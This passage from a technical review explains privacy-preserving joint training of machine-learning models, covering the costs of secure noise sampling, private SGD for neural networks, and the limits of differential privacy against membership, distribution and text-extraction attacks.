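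For the 2018 classification task, gradient perturbation needs $122\times1{,}500=183{,}000$ noise values. The following estimate is not from any of the papers, and it assumes that the 16 participants draw the values one after another:

| | Noise values | Fastest earlier method | Table lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient perturbation | 183,000 | 27 days | 3 hours |
| Output perturbation | 122 | 26 minutes | 7 seconds |

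The figures for output perturbation are somewhat too low, because noise of the correct shape needs about twice as many random draws. The participants could lower the figures for both methods by drawing many values in parallel. They could also prepare the noise before training starts, since it does not depend on the data. The table lookups for gradient perturbation would still transfer about 2.1 terabytes, at 11.59 megabytes per value.

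The running time also depends on the distance between the participants. Over a wide-area network with 16 participants, the earlier methods needed more than 80 minutes per value, while the table lookups needed a quarter of a second. But with two participants on a local network, the new method is only three times faster (0.09 seconds instead of 0.27), and it sends more data than the old one.

### How the approach compares with current systems

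Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) survey the field in *Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy*. From 650 search results and the works connected to them, they selected 22 that combine cryptography with differential privacy for joint training, and they divide these into two groups. In federated learning, the owners compute gradients or models on their own records, and the cryptography protects only the aggregation. In outsourced learning, the owners send encrypted records to servers, which do all the training on encrypted data.

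The survey's main table lists both 2018 methods under federated learning with jointly drawn noise. Two other works that add noise to gradients are in the same category, including the one by Chase and colleagues. Yet according to the survey's text, none of the analysed works draw joint noise for gradients, "likely due to performance overhead". This contradicts the table if it refers to all 22 works, but it is correct for outsourced learning, where the table lists no such work.

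Capano and colleagues also ran their own tests. They trained a small neural network with about 90,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. In the federated tests, 100 owners took part in each round. Without any privacy protection, ordinary training on the pooled data reached an accuracy of 96.6%, and federated training reached 92.3%. With differential privacy, the results depended heavily on who drew the noise:

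| Training and noise | Accuracy at $\varepsilon=1$ | Accuracy at $\varepsilon=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Federated, joint noise | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| Federated, partial noise, half of the owners may collude | 80.0% | 87.7% |
| Federated, partial noise, all but one may collude | 15.2% | 72.7% |
| Federated, full noise from each owner | 39.6% | 69.6% |
| Outsourced, joint noise | 95.6% | 96.5% |

These results support the central idea of the 2018 paper on a task that was not in its experiments. If the owners fear widespread collusion and want a small $\varepsilon$, adding joint noise after aggregation gives them a usable model instead of one that is barely better than guessing. The accuracy gain is only 2.3 percentage points if they expect at most half of the group to collude and accept $\varepsilon=8$.

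Outsourced learning was even more accurate but much slower. One training step took about 1,239 seconds, compared with 3.11 seconds for federated learning with joint noise and 0.25 seconds with partial noise, though the outsourced step processed a larger batch of records. Sampling the joint noise took 2.87 of the 3.11 seconds, an overhead that Capano and colleagues call impractical for federated learning.

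The actual overhead may be larger. The paper gives 2.87 seconds as the time for "a single Gaussian sample", but it is unclear whether this covers the noise for all 90,000 parameters or only one value. If it covers only one value, a real training step would take far longer than 3.11 seconds.

The type of noise also affects the running time. Over a wide-area network with three servers, the sampling protocol took 6.2 seconds for Laplace noise and 18.6 seconds for Gaussian noise. It took 232.6 seconds for discrete Gaussian noise, which consists of whole numbers and suits the limited precision of encrypted arithmetic. Sampling methods for discrete noise often repeat a step until a condition is met, and the number of repetitions can reveal the noise. A secure protocol therefore has to repeat the step a fixed number of times, enough to make failure very unlikely.

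### Extending gradient perturbation to neural networks

The 2018 guarantees require a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. Without convexity, changing one record could greatly change the final parameters, so output perturbation has no useful limit on sensitivity. Gradient perturbation still works, because its noise depends only on how much one record can change each gradient. Wang and colleagues developed a version that needs fewer gradient calculations. They sought only to find parameters at which the gradient is close to zero.

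An earlier method with the same accuracy guarantee computed the gradient over all records at every step. Wang and colleagues use a small random batch of records instead and reuse what earlier steps have revealed, a technique called recursive momentum. Let $v_t$ be the noisy gradient estimate from step $t$, and let $g(\theta)$ be the average gradient of the new batch at parameters $\theta$. The next estimate, before new noise, is

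$$g(\theta_{t+1})+(1-\gamma)\bigl(v_t-g(\theta_t)\bigr).$$

With $\gamma=1$, this estimate is the gradient of the new batch. With a small $\gamma$, it is mostly the old estimate plus the change in the gradient since the last step. Both gradients in that change are computed on the same records, so much of the random error from using a small batch cancels.

This also reduces the sensitivity, provided that the parameters move only a little at each step. Wang and colleagues ensure this with the step size

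$$\eta_t=\min\left\{\frac{\zeta}{L\|v_t\|},\frac{1}{2L}\right\},$$

where $\zeta$ is a small number that also sets the target for the final gradient. The parameters then move by at most $\zeta/L$. Since the loss is $L$-smooth, the gradient of any one record changes by at most $\zeta$. Replacing a record in a batch of size $b$ can therefore change the new estimate by at most

$$\frac{2\bigl((1-\gamma)\zeta+\gamma G\bigr)}{b},$$

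compared with $2G/b$ for an ordinary batch gradient. In practice, the researchers enforce the limits by clipping, which means shortening any gradient, or change in a gradient, that is too long. In their logistic regression tests, the limits were 1 for gradients and 0.01 for changes, and $\gamma$ was 0.01. The sensitivity is then 50 times smaller than usual. Part of this gain is lost because each estimate carries over most of the noise from the previous ones. After a few hundred steps, the accumulated noise in the estimate is still about seven times smaller than with ordinary batch gradients.

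Ignoring constants, the method needs $(n\varepsilon)^{3/2}/d^{3/4}+n\varepsilon/d^{1/2}$ gradient calculations, while the earlier method needed $n^2\varepsilon/d^{1/2}$. For a fixed model and privacy budget, the factor by which this reduces the number of calculations grows with the square root of the number of records. The distributed version combines the owners' batch gradients in a secure computation, as in the 2018 work. If all owners have the same number of records, the accuracy guarantee is the same as for pooled data.

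Wang and colleagues tested their method on logistic regression with a nonconvex penalty, using 32,561 training records from the a9a benchmark. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the test error was 0.352 with pooled data and 0.357 with data split among ten owners, compared with 0.335 without privacy. These figures are probably average losses, because always guessing the more common class would misclassify only about 24% of the records. The best earlier private method had an error of 0.362 and needed 365 passes over the data, while theirs needed 5.

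The neural network experiments compared the new method with DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, which adds noise to clipped batch gradients. On MNIST at $\varepsilon=1.2$, the new method misclassified 4.49% of the test images and DP-SGD misclassified 5.33%. At $\varepsilon=7$, the error rates were 2.91% and 2.93%, so the advantage in accuracy nearly disappeared at the larger privacy budget. A network trained without privacy misclassified about 1%. The new method was also faster, and at $\varepsilon=3$ it matched DP-SGD with 30% of the steps and 40% of the training time.

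CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, was much harder. A network trained from scratch had an error of 47.1% even at $\varepsilon=10$, compared with 49.3% for DP-SGD and 39.5% without privacy. A second network, pretrained on public images, had an error of 29.3% at $\varepsilon=8$. DP-SGD reached 29.4% but took twice as long. Training without privacy gave 18.5%.

On MNIST, splitting the data among up to 16 owners hardly changed the results, but these experiments did not include the time and data needed to draw the noise securely. Wang and colleagues measured those separately for five owners. For the MNIST network, which has about 26,000 parameters, each training step would take 40 minutes, the sum of the times for the individual layers, and 337 gigabytes of data for the garbled circuits. A thousand steps would take 27 days. The CIFAR-10 network that they trained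 from scratch would need about 94 minutes and 804 gigabytes per step.

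## What does the guarantee leave unprotected?

How much protection differential privacy guarantees depends on how large the privacy budget ε must be for the model to be useful. Jayaraman and Evans (2019) tested this in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* by attacking models they had trained with different amounts of noise.

### What attackers could infer in 2019

The researchers trained logistic regressions and small neural networks, each on 10,000 records in 100 classes. The records came from either CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of objects, or Purchase-100, which contains customers' shopping records. The researchers added noise to the gradients and varied ε from 0.01 to 1,000.

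They mainly tried membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the training data. In the simplest version, the attacker knows the model's average loss on its training records. If the loss on a record is lower than that average, the attacker guesses that it was in the training data, because models usually fit the records they trained on better than new ones. Attribute inference also uses the loss, but to fill in a missing field: the attacker tries every possible value and picks the one that brings the loss closest to the average.

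Jayaraman and Evans measured the leakage as the share of training records that the attacker correctly identified minus the share of other records that the attacker mistook for training records. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1.

For logistic regression on CIFAR-100, they first simply added up the budgets of all the training steps. At ε = 10, the model was no better than random guessing, losing about 94% of the accuracy it had when trained without noise, and the leakage was close to 0. At ε = 1,000, the model lost almost no accuracy and the leakage was 0.08. With tighter accounting, a neural network lost 53% of its accuracy at ε = 10 and 24% at ε = 100. At ε = 1,000, its leakage was 0.40.

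The formal guarantee is nearly meaningless at such budgets. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, give a formula that limits the leakage, for a very small δ, to

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

This is 0.24 at ε = 0.5 and 0.46 at ε = 1, but 0.9999 at ε = 10, which rules out practically nothing.

Yet the attacks achieved far less than the bound allowed. At ε = 1,000, the noise is too weak to give a meaningful guarantee, but it still made the attack on the neural network less reliable. The attacker flagged 8,276 records as training data, and 74% of them were. Without noise, the attacker was right 94% of the time and found more of the training records. The noise explains less of the protection for logistic regression, where the attacker was right only 56% of the time even without it, because that model had not fitted its training records closely enough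 to reveal which they were.

In the talk *When Models Learn Too Much*, Evans (2021) said that substantive guarantees for complex models require so much noise that the models become "useless", but that in many cases "a very small amount of privacy noise" seems to stop the attacks. The second observation covers only known attacks, and Jayaraman and Evans warn that "attacks only get better". A hospital cannot take back a model it has already shared, so the model remains exposed to later attacks.

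### Less noise at the same ε

An attacker can learn more when there is less noise, whichever accounting method the owners use to prove their ε. With a tighter method such as zCDP, the owners can prove the same ε with less noise. Jayaraman and Evans found that logistic regression had about the same accuracy and leakage at ε = 10 under Rényi differential privacy, a close relative of zCDP, as at ε = 500 under simple addition.

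The same applies to gradient perturbation in the 2018 paper. Suppose the owners add the noise that Theorem 3.4 prescribes for ε = 0.5 over 1,500 steps. If they applied the standard Gaussian formula to each step and summed the results, they would report an ε of about 28 for the same noise. The smaller ε is just as valid and limits the leakage to about 0.25. But looser accounting would have required more noise to reach ε = 0.5, and the owners give up that extra protection.

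This protection also depends on the experiments having used the correct noise level. If the experiments used the weaker noise that the published figures suggest, the limit on leakage rises to about 0.90 for gradient perturbation (ε = 2.9) and could be as high as 0.99 for output perturbation (ε = 5.5).

The 2018 models could be accurate at a nominal ε of 0.5 because their task was easy to protect. Jayaraman and Evans list the 2018 method among those that work with small privacy budgets in restricted settings, with two classes, few features and a smooth, strongly convex objective. The 2018 classifier had 122 parameters and 50,000 training records. Logistic regression on CIFAR-100, with 50 features and 100 classes, had about 5,000 weights and only 10,000 records. When there are fewer records, each one has more influence on the model, so hiding that influence takes more noise, and the noise disturbs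 many more weights.

### Private training in 2025 and 2026

Large neural networks no longer need a huge ε to be useful. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter language model at ε ≤ 2. They averaged the gradients of about 518,000 text sequences at each step, which diluted the noise. When they gave the model the beginnings of about a million training passages, it reproduced none of the continuations, even approximately.

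The loss of accuracy was still large. Sinha and colleagues compare the model's usefulness with that of non-private models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the private model scored 11%, while a non-private Google model of the same size scored 40%.

Part of this cost may be unavoidable. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, analysed one pass through shuffled data in $M$ noisy steps. They proved that the noise, measured relative to the largest gradient one record may contribute, must be at least

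$$\sigma\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}},$$

or else a worst-case attacker can do much better than guessing. For 1,000 steps, the threshold is 0.27. Below it, the attacker can keep both the rate of false alarms and the rate of missed records at or below 28%. In their experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced accuracy substantially.

The proof does not cover the 2018 method directly, because that method uses every record at every step. The proof also assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update. Someone who only queries a finished language model sees much less, and *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) criticises standard private training for defending against people who hold the model's weights, even though deployed models expose only their outputs. In joint training, however, the assumption is realistic, because every hospital receives each noisy gradient and keeps the final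 parameters.

Attacks have also improved. The most accurate membership attack in the tests by Liu and colleagues compared the model with a reference model trained on other data. This comparison helps the attacker distinguish a record in the model's training data from one that is just easy to predict.

### One record is not one patient

The 2018 guarantee covers the replacement of one record. If a patient has ten records, one for each hospital visit, a nominal ε of 0.5 becomes 5 for that patient. The patient's data can then change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 148 instead of 1.6.

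The owners can merge each patient's visits into one record, or limit the number of records per patient and increase the noise accordingly. Patients who attend several hospitals are harder to handle, because the hospitals would have to identify the patients they share without showing one another their patient lists.

Protecting a whole hospital takes far more noise than protecting a single record. If all of a hospital's records may change, the size of its data set no longer reduces its influence. In the example with 100 hospitals and 500 records each, the noise scale for output perturbation would rise from 0.008 to 4. Such protection is realistic only with a very large number of owners. In the 2018 experiments with 50,000 owners, each owner had one record, so protecting a record also protected its owner. Only 27% of the systems in the 2026 survey by Capano and colleagues protect whole users.

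The same problem arises with text. In *VaultGemma*, the protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). A long document can fill several sequences, and the same document can appear in the training data up to seven times. The guarantee applies to each copy separately, so a sequence that appears seven times has an ε of up to 14.

### Facts about a whole hospital

Differential privacy hides individuals while letting the model reveal general patterns, but a data owner may want to keep some of those patterns secret too. In *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, Suri and Evans (2021) studied attacks that infer facts about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women or the racial mix of a lender's customers. They call this distribution inference and point out that competitors who train a model together could use it against one another.

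In one experiment, the target models estimated patients' ages from X-rays of their hands. The attacker trained hundreds of similar models on data with known shares of women, then trained another network to estimate the share from a model's parameters. The network's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.001, so they were typically off by about three percentage points. By the researchers' measure, the attack revealed as much as a random sample of about 269 patients. Most other attacks were much weaker. Estimates of the share of white people in census data were little better than always guessing 50%.

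These models had no privacy noise, but there is little reason to expect noise to help. In a hospital with 500 records, replacing one woman's record with a man's changes the share of women by only 0.2 percentage points, so noise that hides the replacement can still leave the share detectable.

*Dissecting Distribution Inference*, a 2022 follow-up by Suri, Lu and colleagues, tested this on census data. The attacker had to tell whether women made up half of the people in the training data or a different share. Without noise, the attacker was right 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Training with differential privacy reduced this to 69.3% at ε = 1 and 73.4% at ε = 0.12. But when the attacker trained comparison models with the same noise, the success rate rose to 86.4% and 91.5%, respectively. Organisations often publish their ε, so an attacker could do this in practice.

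Results were more mixed on the researchers' second measure, the number of sampled records that would reveal as much. It fell from 4.2 to 2.9 at ε = 1 and rose to 4.8 at ε = 0.12. The noise therefore gave no dependable protection, although the results do not show that it generally makes the problem worse. The evidence on Texas hospital records is unclear because Suri and colleagues describe almost no risk, but their table lists average success rates of about 82% for the same attack.

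Their best defence was to change the data before training. If an owner discards records until men and women are equally represented, the model can no longer reveal the original ratio directly. This reduced the attacker's success on the census data to below 57%. But the owner has to know which fact to hide, and loses data. A hospital with 1,000 patients, 70% of them women, would have to discard 400 records. The 2018 methods would then need two-thirds more noise if the hospital had the smallest data set in the group.

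Joint training may provide some protection, because the attacker sees only a model of the combined data. If only two hospitals take part, each can account for its own patients and draw conclusions about the other's. Isolating one hospital among a hundred should be much harder, but neither paper tested this. Evans told a 2021 workshop that differential privacy bounds "some (but not all)" types of inference risk.

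### Text that a model can still produce

Language models can also reproduce passages of their training text. Liu and colleagues show that neither a small ε nor resistance to membership inference rules this out. Differential privacy limits how much training on a record can raise the probability of a passage, whereas extraction depends on how high that probability is in the end. Let $p_0$ be the chance of guessing the passage from general knowledge, and let $p_1$ be the chance of obtaining it from the model. With δ = 0, the bound is

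$$p_1\le\frac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon-1+1/p_0}.$$

At ε = 0.5, a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a patient number stays below two in a billion. The probability of a passage with $p_0=0.5$ can rise to 0.62. Even a program that always prints the same famous poem satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, because its output does not depend on anyone's data.

A predictable sentence from a patient's record is hardly a leak, since the model could have produced it without the record, but a predictable sentence from a copyrighted book can still be a problem for the copyright owner. Liu and colleagues therefore propose to measure extraction by the number of queries an attacker would need. A model is $(l,b)$-inextractable if obtaining any protected passage of $l$ tokens takes at least $2^b$ queries on average. To estimate $b$, they rank all possible next tokens by probability at each position.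 If the correct token has rank $r$, even an attacker with ideal settings has at most a $1/r$ chance of getting it. For ranks of 1, 2 and 4, the chance of obtaining all three tokens is at most one in eight, so $b=3$.

They then trained GPT-2, an older language model, on emails from the energy company Enron with various privacy budgets. Differential privacy reduced extraction, but lowering ε did not reduce it by orders of magnitude, especially for ten-token passages.

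Other defences had larger effects in a separate test on book text with Llama 3.1, a newer model. Training it to follow instructions and avoid verbatim copying cut the share of passages extractable at $b=32$ from 20% to 0.4%. Limiting the token probabilities that users could see reduced the share to 0.03%. These defences have no mathematical guarantee. The two tests used different models and texts, so the results do not show which defence is better overall.

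The results do not contradict *VaultGemma*, which detected no copying. That test looked for 50-token continuations in the model's actual output, while Liu and colleagues estimated an attacker's chances of success with ideal settings, including for much shorter passages.

### False inputs and colluding servers

The remaining gaps are in the training process. If a hospital breaks the semi-honest assumption and submits an invented model or gradient, the others cannot tell which hospital ruined the result, because the inputs are secret. A hospital could also claim to have only one record. Because the noise depends on the size of the smallest data set, this would make the noise 500 times larger in the example with 500 records per hospital.

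Honest hospitals keep their differential privacy despite false inputs if the protocol still adds the correct noise, because each of their patients' influence on the average stays within the same limit. But false inputs can make it easier to infer facts about the data as a whole. Suri and colleagues report that attackers who insert manipulated training data have been highly effective at this, including when several participants train a model together.

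The secure computation could reject inputs that are too large. In the 2018 setting, an honest gradient has length at most 1, excluding the penalty term. If the computation enforced this limit, one dishonest hospital among 100 could shift the average by at most 0.02 per step. Such a check would not detect a gradient within the limit that was computed from invented patients.

In the two-server version, servers that collude see every hospital's model or gradient before the protocol adds noise, so differential privacy does not protect against them. The danger is greatest for an owner with a single record. In logistic regression, that owner's gradient, without the penalty term, is the patient's list of measurements multiplied by one number. If the list includes a known constant, as it often does, the servers can work out the multiplier and recover all the measurements.

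Hospitals can reduce this risk by choosing servers run by independent organisations. Otherwise they have to accept either a slower many-party protocol or the larger error from local noise.
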